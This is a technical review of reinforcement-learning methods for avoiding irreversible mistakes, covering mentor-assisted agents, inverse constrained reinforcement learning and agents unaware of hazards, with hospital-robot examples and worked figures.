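Step 2, a version of the standard learning algorithm Hedge, limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and step 3 limits the risk from each mistake. If inputs have $n$ features, the number of mistakes is of order $T r^n$, ignoring logarithms and constants. Each mistake adds a risk of at most $Lr$, because the mentor took the same action for an input within $r$ of the current one. The total risk is therefore of order $L\,T\,r^{n+1}$. With $r = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$, regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, while the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

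With one feature and a million steps, $r$ is 0.0001. The agent asks at random on one step in ten, or 100,000 times, and at most about 10,000 more times because an input is unfamiliar. It makes around 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most $0.0001L$, so the total risk is about 1% if $L = 1$. The omitted factors would raise this risk considerably.

Neither part of the algorithm would be enough alone. Without step 3, any of the 100 mistakes could be fatal. An agent that only copied the nearest answer within $r$ could be wrong at every step, adding up to $TLr$ of risk in total. Keeping that small would require $r$ to be well below $1/T$, and covering the interval would then take more than $T$ questions. An agent in the negative theorem is in the same position, since the policy class there has a VC dimension of $f$ and becomes more varied as the run gets longer. When the dimension is fixed,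 the mentor's answers in some places help determine what the mentor would do in others.

The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or $\sigma$. Because it never sees a payoff, it behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, so the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The agent therefore doesn't need to know which hazards the mentor is avoiding. This can help a planner with unknown constraints a great deal, provided the mentor knows about the hazards.

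### Transitions that cannot be undone

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs and counts only the avoidance of catastrophe. It gives the robot no reward for deliveries and doesn't account for whether the mentor would have reached better states. Plaut and colleagues include both factors in their 2025 paper, for MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with that of the mentor, who starts in the same state and acts separately. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$, however well it behaves afterwards.

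Their proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first starts with a learning algorithm that sees the right answer after every step. To ask fewer questions, the agent asks on a random fraction of steps and runs the algorithm only on those. If the original algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, an agent that asks on one step in ten makes at most 100 on average, because an error persists for an average of ten steps before an answer exposes it.

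The second adds the check for unfamiliar states from step 3. It works with any algorithm that makes few enough mistakes, whereas the 2024 proof covered only one.

The third paper shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Avoiding catastrophe doesn't generally guarantee high reward, since a robot can avoid catastrophe by staying on its charger. But this agent's guarantee holds for every payoff function, so what counts as a catastrophe can be chosen after the run. The proof uses payoffs that capture the risk of ending up in different states from the mentor. If the total added risk is at most $R$, the distribution of the agent's states stays within $R$ of the mentor's at every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states loses at most $TR$ over the run. If rewards also satisfy local generalisation, taking worse actions in those states loses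 at most another $R$. A second version of the argument doesn't need this assumption. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $R = 0.001$, the agent loses about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000.

Combining the reductions gives a regret of order

$$L\,T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\Big(d\ln T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. With a finite Littlestone dimension, that dimension takes the place of $d$ and the term $1/\sigma$ disappears. The number of questions grows with the same power of $T$. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first result to show that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown and unbounded environment where mistakes may be permanent.

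The rate is very slow if there are many features. The table leaves out every factor except the power of $T$.

| Features | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks only 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3/4 = 0.75$ | 31,600 | $10^8$ |
| 10 | $21/22 \approx 0.95$ | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

At one decision per second, $10^8$ steps take about three years, and $10^{44}$ steps take far longer than the age of the universe. The regret bound is weaker still because of its logarithm. For a million steps, with $L = d = 1$ and without the $1/\sigma$ term, it is about 437,000 for one feature and over 7 million for ten, although no agent can lose more than a million in that many steps.

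The rate is so slow because the agent has to collect answers all over an $n$-dimensional space, not because some transitions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 algorithm by Ortner and Ryabko has exactly the same exponent, though it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

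### Advisors, rollouts and maps

Two papers from 2019 had already given regret bounds for agents that get help in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Both assume a finite number of states, so an agent that runs long enough could in principle ask about every state.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the agent delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor can perform poorly, but must never enter a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers the value the agent can obtain. The advisor must also have a probability above some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run. Kosoy calls an advisor who meets both conditions $\varepsilon$-sane.

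The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It updates the probabilities after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

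Suppose a robot has three equally likely hypotheses about a junction. Under two of them, turning left is best, and the advisor turns left one time in ten. Under the third, the left turn is a trap, so the advisor never takes it. The robot can't turn left yet, so it delegates to the advisor. If left is safe, the advisor will turn left after ten delegations on average, which rules out the third hypothesis. The robot can then turn left every time and do much better than the advisor. If the advisor keeps turning right, the first two hypotheses lose probability until the robot drops them.

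A robot that drops hypotheses risks dropping the true one. With $N$ hypotheses, the probability of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 10% for three hypotheses and $\eta = 0.05$. In Kosoy's theorem, $\eta$ is smaller for longer horizons.

For a discount factor $\gamma$, the horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy's regret bound grows as the horizon to the power $3/4$, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power $1/4$. Ignoring other factors, a horizon of 10,000 steps would mean a loss of about 1,000 and ten delegations, but those factors are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the unspecified constant set to one, the bound is informative only for horizons above 32 million steps, even if recoverable mistakes cause no loss. The bound also contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, and the list of hypotheses must include the true one.

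*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) gives the learner a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and asks for rollouts, which are samples of what would happen if it followed that policy. In a large class of MDPs with permanent mistakes, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the number of sampled transitions it needs grows only as $\ln T$. It also outperformed two standard optimistic algorithms, R-MAX and UCRL, in small grid worlds. But the learner needs a simulator, or someone who can safely try the policy elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues add that in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to $T$, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

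The table compares the three approaches, leaving out every factor except the horizon.

| Work | Help the agent gets | What it must have from the start | Regret over a million steps | Requests over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The advisor's action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | 31,600 | 32 delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | Rollouts of the learner's policy | A safe source of rollouts | 1,000 | 14 sampled transitions |
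| Plaut and colleagues, one feature | The mentor's action | The mentor's policy class and a measure of similarity | 31,600 | 31,600 questions |

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, while Plaut and colleagues measure it only against the mentor's performance.

A map can also replace a mentor. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies MDPs whose states may divide into regions that an agent can't leave or can't return to. The learner isn't given the rewards or the transition probabilities, but it is given the transition graph, which shows where each action could lead. It uses the graph to work out which regions are safe to explore with ordinary methods. A robot with a complete floor plan could use this approach, but a robot that doesn't know whether brushing against a table will topple a vase couldn't, because it lacks such a graph.

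### Is the mentor available, consistent and safe?

These models assume that the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, but a car on a motorway may have less than a second to wait. Missed questions do the most damage in unfamiliar situations, because the agent has no answer from a similar situation to limit the harm. In the one-feature example for the 2024 algorithm, up to about 10,000 questions come from unfamiliar inputs, so a mentor who misses 1% of them would leave the agent to guess up to about 100 times. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and are interested in agents that instead learn caution from bad but survivable experiences.

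Availability may also get worse as the agent improves. A nurse who takes the controls every few minutes knows what the robot is doing, but one who is called once a month has had little practice when an unusual situation comes up. Most calls in these algorithms are random checks, often in ordinary situations, so she can't tell from a call that anything is unusual.

The mentor must also be consistent. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy from a class the agent knows. Suppose one nurse steers safely round the left of a bed and another steers safely round the right. A robot that follows the first nurse for half the manoeuvre and the second for the rest may hit the bed. Kosoy's advisor may act at random, but each action must still be safe in the long run.

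Safety is the hardest condition to check, since the agent can't detect an unsafe mentor in either model. A constraint the mentor doesn't know about stays unknown to the agent. If nobody has told the nurse about a new oxygen line under the carpet, the robot will learn to drive over it, and its regret will be zero by the 2024 measure because she would have done the same.

### Can the agent tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

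The agent needs to know the distance from its present state to the nearest relevant answer, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes two states similar. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing this distance to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem. If the detector classifies an unfamiliar state as familiar, the agent acts on an answer that may not apply, and the limit on the harm from a mistake no longer holds.

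A missing feature causes a more basic failure. Suppose the robot's sensors can't detect whether a drip stand is connected to a patient. The nurse pushes unconnected stands aside and steers round connected ones. The two situations look identical to the robot, so the distance between them is zero, but the right actions differ. Local generalisation therefore fails for every value of $L$, and a better detector working from the same sensor data wouldn't help. The theorems exclude this case because they assume that the agent observes the whole state.

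Sharp boundaries are also a problem, even when the sensors are good. In the one-feature example, the bound on the total added risk was about $0.01L$. If one action goes from safe to fatal over a hundredth of a unit of distance, as at the edge of a staircase, $L$ is about 100. The bound is then about 1, which guarantees nothing. To make it useful, the agent would need a longer run or a description of its situation that spreads out the states near the edge.

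Even when every assumption holds, the agent learns what the mentor does but not why. A robot that has learned a nurse's route to the pharmacy may always keep to the far side of the corridor at a certain door without knowing whether she was avoiding a hazard or following habit. If the hospital then sends it to the laboratory, it has to ask again. A robot that had worked out the constraint behind her detour could use it to plan the new route.

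## Can constraints be inferred from what others do and avoid?

A robot can sometimes work out a constraint by watching someone who already respects it. If a nurse who knows the route to the pharmacy well always takes a detour round one patch of carpet, the patch is probably off limits. Recordings of her earlier trips are enough, so she doesn't have to be on call, as a mentor does. Researchers call this approach inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a demonstrator's reward.

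*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a way to infer constraints from the trajectories a demonstrator didn't take. It assumes that the demonstrations are safe and that the learner knows the demonstrator's objective and dynamics. If the demonstrator did as well as the constraints allow, any trajectory that does better must break a constraint somewhere. Suppose such a trajectory crosses four squares. If safe demonstrations cross three of them, the fourth must be unsafe. If they cross only two, at least one of the others is unsafe, but the learner can't tell which. The method can therefore identify only part of the true constraint with certainty.

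### Three routes and ten trips

People don't always take the best option, so a learner needs to know how surprising a detour would be if nothing were forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator picks better trajectories more often. For a trajectory $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ and a set of constraints $C$,

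$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \xi \text{ breaks no constraint in } C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all allowed trajectories. The parameter $\beta$ describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. The demonstrator chooses randomly when $\beta$ is 0 and almost always takes the best trajectory when $\beta$ is high.

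Suppose there are three routes, worth 3, 2 and 1, and $\beta = 1$.

| Route | Worth | Probability if all are allowed | Probability if the first is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Third | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

In ten demonstrations, everyone takes the second route. If the first were allowed, the probability that nobody would take it is $0.335^{10}$, or about 0.00002, so a constraint is a much better explanation than chance. With the first route ruled out, the probability that nobody would take the third is $0.731^{10}$, or about 0.04. This is weaker evidence of a constraint, because people have little reason to take the worst route anyway.

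How much weaker the inference is depends on what the learner believed beforehand. If it gave each of the two unused routes a 1% chance of being forbidden, the ten trips raise that chance to about 99.9% for the first and only 19% for the third. The gap is wider with a more skilled demonstrator. With $\beta = 5$, if both routes are allowed, the probability of never taking the first in ten trips is practically zero, while the probability of never taking the third is about 0.94. A learner can therefore infer a great deal from an expert's behaviour about whether tempting options are forbidden, but almost nothing about whether poor ones are.

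### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate sets of constraints as equally likely beforehand, so they look for the set that makes the demonstrations most probable. Each constraint removes trajectories from $Z(C)$, which raises the probability of those that remain. Without some restraint, the best set would forbid everything that nobody did. They avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment, and adding them greedily:

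1. Compute the probability that a demonstrator who obeys the constraints found so far would break each candidate.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
3. Pick the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. Check how much closer this constraint brings the model's predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement is larger than a threshold, add the constraint and repeat. Otherwise stop.

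After any number of steps, the chosen set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

Step 4 measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability of the second route. Forbidding the first route reduces the divergence by 1.09, and then forbidding the third reduces it by 0.31. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their experiments, so the algorithm would forbid the third route too. It would do so even after a single trip, when the chance of missing the third route is 73%, because the divergence depends on the proportions among the demonstrations and not on their number. Scobee and Sastry chose the measure for that reason, but it also means that the threshold does little to stop the algorithm from inferring constraints from too few demonstrations.

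In a test on a 9 by 9 grid, a simulated agent had to get from one bottom corner to the other. From 100 demonstrations, the method recovered constraints on a feature, an action and several states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move anyway. The method inferred more false constraints when it had few demonstrations or a low threshold.

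In a second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but also marked three free squares as part of it. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, though the ones it marked made visits to the missed squares unlikely.

Later work relaxes the restriction to small, predictable worlds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 2020 method replaces the yes-or-no constraint with a neural network, and alternates between finding a good policy under the current constraint and correcting the constraint where that policy differs from the experts' behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and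 Sastry, 2021) handles actions with uncertain results, and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraint. Risk tolerance matters if, for example, a nurse keeps a metre away from a drip stand because her trolley drifts. The floor next to the stand isn't forbidden, but the risk of drifting into the stand from there is higher than she accepts.

### Reward or constraint?

All these methods assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the field makes this assumption so that the constraint can be identified, because different combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same behaviour. In the three-route example, a learner that did not know the reward could not tell whether the first route was forbidden or the demonstrators disliked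 it.

The difference between a dislike and a constraint matters when the task changes. If the first route becomes valuable enough, its value can outweigh a dislike but not a constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that treating a constraint as part of the reward can fail even on the original task.

The household robot shows why. Under its limit of 0.45, the best policy crosses the rug on half of its trips. To explain this behaviour by reward alone, a learner has to find a penalty that makes the two routes equally good. A penalty of 1 for crossing the rug makes both routes worth 8.1. But with that penalty, crossing the rug on every trip is just as good, even though it breaks the limit.

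A penalty can't always be shared between tasks either. Suppose another demonstrator values the delivery at 20 instead of 10. The best feasible policy is still to take the rug half the time, but the penalty that explains it is 2. This demonstrator would always take the rug if the penalty were 1, and the first one would never take it if the penalty were 2.

One way to separate reward from constraint is to watch people where the constraint is absent. Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward from their volunteers crossing the empty floor, then added the obstacle and attributed the change in behaviour to it. A hospital could do the same with trips recorded before and after it installed new equipment, if nothing else changed in between.

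Even a correctly inferred constraint may not apply elsewhere. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as constraints, but a car with a stronger engine needs to keep only the speed limit. It is more dangerous when an inferred constraint is too loose for a new situation. Liu and colleagues point out that the safe gap between merging cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, so a gap learned from slow traffic on a dry road could be much too short on a fast, wet one.

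### Staying within combinations of safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues avoid the question of why demonstrators behave as they do. Their method, CoCoRL, needs only demonstrations that are safe, and the demonstrators may all have different, unknown rewards. It describes each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by its feature expectations $f(\pi_i)$, which are expected discounted totals of quantities such as time spent on the rug. It then allows any policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

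$$S = \Big\{\pi : f(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i),\ \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\}.$$

If each cost is a weighted sum of the features, every policy in $S$ is safe, because an average of costs within a limit is also within the limit. For example, if one person always takes the corridor and another takes the rug on 40% of trips, the household robot may take the rug on up to 40% of trips. At 40%, its expected reward is 8.46, slightly below the 8.55 that the true limit would allow. Without further assumptions, the robot can't safely go beyond 40%, because the limit might be exactly 40%.

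The features have to capture what makes behaviour dangerous. For example, the two nurses steer round opposite sides of a bed. If the only feature is distance from the left wall, driving straight into the bed has the same average distance as a mixture of their routes, so the method would allow it. Counting visits to each square solves this, but the number of features then grows with the size of the hospital.

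If the demonstrators are also optimal for a wide enough range of rewards, their behaviour eventually reaches every corner of the true safe set that matters, and the robot loses no reward by staying inside $S$. For a safe set with ten corners and a 5% chance of any remaining loss, a bound from Lindner and colleagues requires about 1,060 demonstrated policies. The learner must also estimate each demonstrator's average behaviour. With ten features, three constraints, 200 demonstrators and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound requires about 47,000 recorded runs from each demonstrator to stay within 0.1 of every limit with 95% probability, which is more than any hospital would have.

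In experiments, CoCoRL needed far fewer demonstrations. The first tests used 10 by 10 grids with 20 goals and ten squares the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, not even one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards. Choosing the best policy from the demonstrations worked as well as CoCoRL until the researchers changed how actions moved the agent. The copied policies then became unsafe, while CoCoRL's limits on the features still held.

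The second test used synthetic demonstrations of driving through a simulated road junction. In one version, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight on. CoCoRL remained safe and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the optimiser occasionally failed to find a policy inside it, so the car waited before the junction instead. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with earning reward.

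### Choosing a level of confidence

CoCoRL forbids whatever the demonstrations don't cover, while Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose how cautious to be. For each trajectory, their method estimates the share of people who would judge it safe. Because the demonstrations are limited, this estimate is a probability distribution, and the method uses a low value from it instead of the average.

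Suppose a learner has three safe demonstrations similar to a trajectory and no evidence against it. The model's average estimate of the trajectory's safety is 0.8, but a user who wants 90% confidence must use 0.56. With 18 similar demonstrations, the 90% figure rises to about 0.89, so the learner can relax the constraint as evidence accumulates. If the resulting policy's reward is too low, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence.

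Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway tasks based on recordings of human drivers, repeating every experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that broke a constraint fell below 30% for four of the five robots. For a walking robot at 80% confidence, that share fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations brought higher reward. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

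These results show that changing the confidence setting changes the violation rate, but they don't show that a stated confidence of 70% is accurate. The stated confidence is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, while the experiments measure how many trajectories break the true one. A constraint that is too lax could rarely matter, or it could affect every trip. A violation rate just under 20% is also far too high for a robot working near drip stands.

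### Labels and written rules

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to tell when it has gone wrong. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, therefore infer constraints from trajectories that someone has labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. Labelling whole trajectories also covers constraints that depend on history. For example, passing a sleeping patient once may be fine, but passing five times in ten minutes is not, even though each pass looks the same.

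When a whole trajectory is labeled unsafe, the label doesn't identify which step was at fault. Low and Kumar train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, to estimate the probability that each step is safe. They multiply these probabilities to get the probability for the whole trajectory. A hundred steps at 0.999 give about 0.90, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the product to about 0.09. To match the labels, the network has to assign low probabilities to the steps that, in context, distinguish the unsafe trajectories.

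The robot then maximises reward while keeping the average predicted probability of a safe trajectory above a threshold. Low and Kumar found that its policy also needs the network's summary of the past to comply fully with constraints that depend on history. Similarly, the agent in Castellano and colleagues' example had to track how much of its damage budget it had used.

To get the labels, someone has to produce unsafe trajectories. Low and Kumar took theirs from an earlier run of ordinary reinforcement learning with no constraint, and labeled them with a programmed rule. This does no harm in a simulator, but someone in a hospital would have to break the rule many times before the robot could learn it.

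A robot can learn a constraint from a written rule without an accident happening first, even if nobody has been tempted to break the rule. "Keep trolleys out of the scanner room" is equally clear whether or not the room is a useful short cut. But connecting the words to what the robot observes is difficult. It has to recognise the scanner room and decide whether the robot itself counts as a trolley. A rule such as "be quiet at night" also doesn't specify how much noise is allowed.

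Text can provide evidence about constraints that behaviour doesn't, and vice versa. Scobee and Sastry suggest restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, which could naturally be drawn from notices or staff manuals. In the three-route example, suppose a half-legible notice raises the initial chance that the third route is forbidden from 1% to 50%. Ten trips that avoid the route then raise that chance to about 96%, compared with 19% after the same trips without the notice.

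### Imagining the unsafe alternatives

Earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings often need some examples of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the examples in a learned model. Their method, CF-KKT, extends the idea of cheaper trajectories to robots whose dynamics nobody has written down:

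1. Learn a model of the dynamics from safe expert demonstrations.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, vary the actions at random, and use the model to predict what would happen.
3. Keep the variations that would earn more than the expert's actions, counting the estimated value of where they end.
4. Train a neural network to mark these variations as unsafe and the expert's own behaviour as safe.

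If the expert is optimal and both the model and the value estimate are exact, every variation kept in step 3 must break a constraint, since otherwise the expert would have chosen it. To help locate the constraint boundary, the training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at a constrained optimum. Roughly, if a small change in the expert's actions would still increase the reward, a constraint must rule out that change.

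On four simulated mazes, the researchers compared the predicted unsafe region with the true one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, and ICSDICE, an earlier method, averaged 0.43. The researchers then tested both methods on five tasks from a physics simulator, each with a hidden constraint. Both methods were given 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, and ICSDICE was also given 200,000 steps of other behaviour, some of it unsafe. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which the resulting robot broke the constraint.

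| Robot | Hidden constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Limit on the speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Limit on the angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | No going back beyond a line | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

ICSDICE's results varied widely over the ten runs, so the exact ratios mean little, but CF-KKT had the lower average on every task. On each task, at least 92% of the imagined alternatives the method kept would have broken the constraint, as they should.

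Both parts of the training were necessary. When trained with only the imagined alternatives, the network rejected every step in the other behaviour, and the robots barely did their tasks. Training with only the KKT conditions made it too permissive on four of the five tasks.

Only the constraint is learned "without unsafe data". The researchers still trained the final policies on the 200,000 steps of other behaviour, after filtering out whatever the learned constraint rejected. The method also relies on knowing the reward. When they replaced the true reward with one learned from examples, violations on the second ant task rose from about 15 steps to 89.

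### When demonstrators err or were never tempted

A single demonstration that breaks a constraint can prevent an algorithm from inferring it. If one of the ten people in the three-route example had taken the first route by mistake, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would discard that constraint in step 2. The other nine trips would still be strong evidence for the constraint, because without it the chance that at most one of the ten people would take the best route is about 1 in 2,700. Scobee and Sastry suggest that later work relax the requirement that no demonstration break the constraint. CoCoRL has the same weakness. If the household's demonstrations include someone who always crosses the rug, the robot may cross it on every trip.

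Demonstrators can also miss a better option for reasons other than a constraint. A nurse who doesn't know about a new lift will keep using the old one, and a learner that assumes she is an expert will conclude that the new lift is forbidden. CF-KKT would make the same mistake, because it treats any improvement on the expert as a violation. Zhang, Chou and Chiu saw a related error when they used a single demonstration to estimate how far back a robot could safely go. The true limit was −3. They estimated −2.98 for the half-cheetah, but −2.05 for an ant whose demonstration fitted the assumption of optimality less well. The error made the robot too cautious, which is usually less harmful than making it not cautious enough.

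When demonstrators have nothing to gain by violating a constraint, their behavior provides no evidence of it, and the methods make opposite assumptions about what is allowed. Suppose the nurse's trips to the pharmacy never go near the scanner room. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have no basis for forbidding the room, so a robot sent to the laboratory might cut through it. CoCoRL would not allow that route because the demonstrations don't cover it, but it might not find any other route to the laboratory.

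Observing trips with a different purpose might help, though more trips to the pharmacy wouldn't. If the third route were worth 4 on some other errand and people still took the second, worth 2, the probability of this happening by chance on ten such trips would be less than one in a billion. A designer who can choose what to record should therefore look for errands that would make the doubtful option attractive, or ask about it directly if there are none.

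Even then, the learner can attribute a detour only to something it represents. If the robot's map has squares of floor but no oxygen lines, the robot will explain the nurse's detour by treating the squares where the line runs as forbidden, which will be wrong once someone moves the line.

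## What if a hazard is missing from the learner's model?

If a robot's model cannot represent oxygen lines, the robot cannot consider whether one runs under the carpet. This is unawareness, which differs from uncertainty, where the agent has listed a possibility and given it some probability, however small.

Suppose a patient's alarm goes off when the hospital robot crosses a patch of carpet. The robot's model includes two explanations. The alarm may be a coincidence, which has a 5% chance on any crossing, or a loose floorboard may be shaking the patient's monitor, which would set off the alarm on half of crossings. The actual cause, which is missing from the model, is that the robot's wheels are squeezing an oxygen line. If the alarm also goes off on the next two crossings, the robot's beliefs change as follows.

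| Explanation | Before any alarm | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Loose floorboard | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Squeezed oxygen line | Not in the model | – | – | – |

Bayes' rule can raise a 1% suspicion to 91% in three steps, but it can't raise a probability of zero or add a hazard that is missing from the model. So the robot becomes confident in the best explanation its model contains. It may then cross the patch more slowly to avoid shaking the floorboard, which squeezes the line for longer.

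A learner's model can miss a hazard by giving it zero probability or by having no row for it, and ordinary Bayesian updating can't repair either gap. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) illustrates the first with French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but saw no link between them. Syphilis is an example of the second, since Europeans before Columbus had no such disease to link to anything.

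### Discovering new actions

An agent can still know that its model is incomplete and look for what is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that may be unaware of some of its own actions, like someone who starts a video game without reading the instructions. The agent has a special "explore" action, which leaves it in the same state but may make it aware of an action it didn't know it had. The chance of this is $D(j,t)$, where $j$ is the number of undiscovered actions in that state and $t-1$ is the number of times the agent has already explored there without success.

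In their simplest example, the agent knows one action and knows that exactly one other exists. It even knows how much better the other one pays. It doesn't know what the action is, and $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, so its first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, its second with probability 1/9, and so on. The chance that it finds nothing in $t$ attempts is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\Big) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)} > \frac12.$$

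However long it searches, the agent is more likely than not to miss the better action.

In general, whether a learner can be guaranteed to reach near-optimal behaviour depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities, $\sum_t D(1,t)$. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and undiscovered actions could improve on the known ones. (With only one state and several missing actions, the sum uses $D(j,t)$ instead.) If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX learns to behave near-optimally. URMAX is a version of R-MAX that explores in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to $\ln(4N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure.

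With 20 states and $\delta = 0.05$, the target sum is about 7.4. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agent needs 738 attempts per state. If the chance falls as $1/(t+1)$, it needs about 2,440. If the chance falls so fast that the sum of the chances after $T$ attempts is only $\ln(\ln T + 1)$, it needs about $10^{694}$. Learning is still possible in principle in that last case, but it would take far too long in practice, and Halpern and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can avoid the problem.

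URMAX doesn't require the number of states, the number of actions or the largest reward, but it does require $D$. This means that even though the agent can't say what it is missing, it must know how likely it is to find it.

### When the discovery is a harm

An undiscovered hazard is worse than an undiscovered action because the agent can set off the hazard with actions it already uses. If the agent never explores, it only misses some reward from the actions it hasn't found, since they have no effect until it finds them.

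Exploring is also harmless in Halpern and colleagues' model, apart from any reward lost. If the robot can discover a hazard only by setting it off, the product above is instead its chance of avoiding harm. When the sum of the probabilities is infinite, which was the condition for learning, a robot that keeps exploring is certain to cause harm eventually. With $D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)^2$, it has a better than even chance of never causing any. URMAX would also be poorly suited to this search, because it inherits R-MAX's optimism about whatever it hasn't yet tried.

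The original result still applies to ways of looking for hazards that don't change the ward, such as reading incident reports or walking the route with a nurse. If each hour of reading has a 1% chance of revealing a particular hazard, 300 hours leave about a 5% chance of missing it. If the chance in hour $t$ falls as $1/(t+1)^2$, almost all the benefit comes in the first few hours, and the hospital should then try something else.

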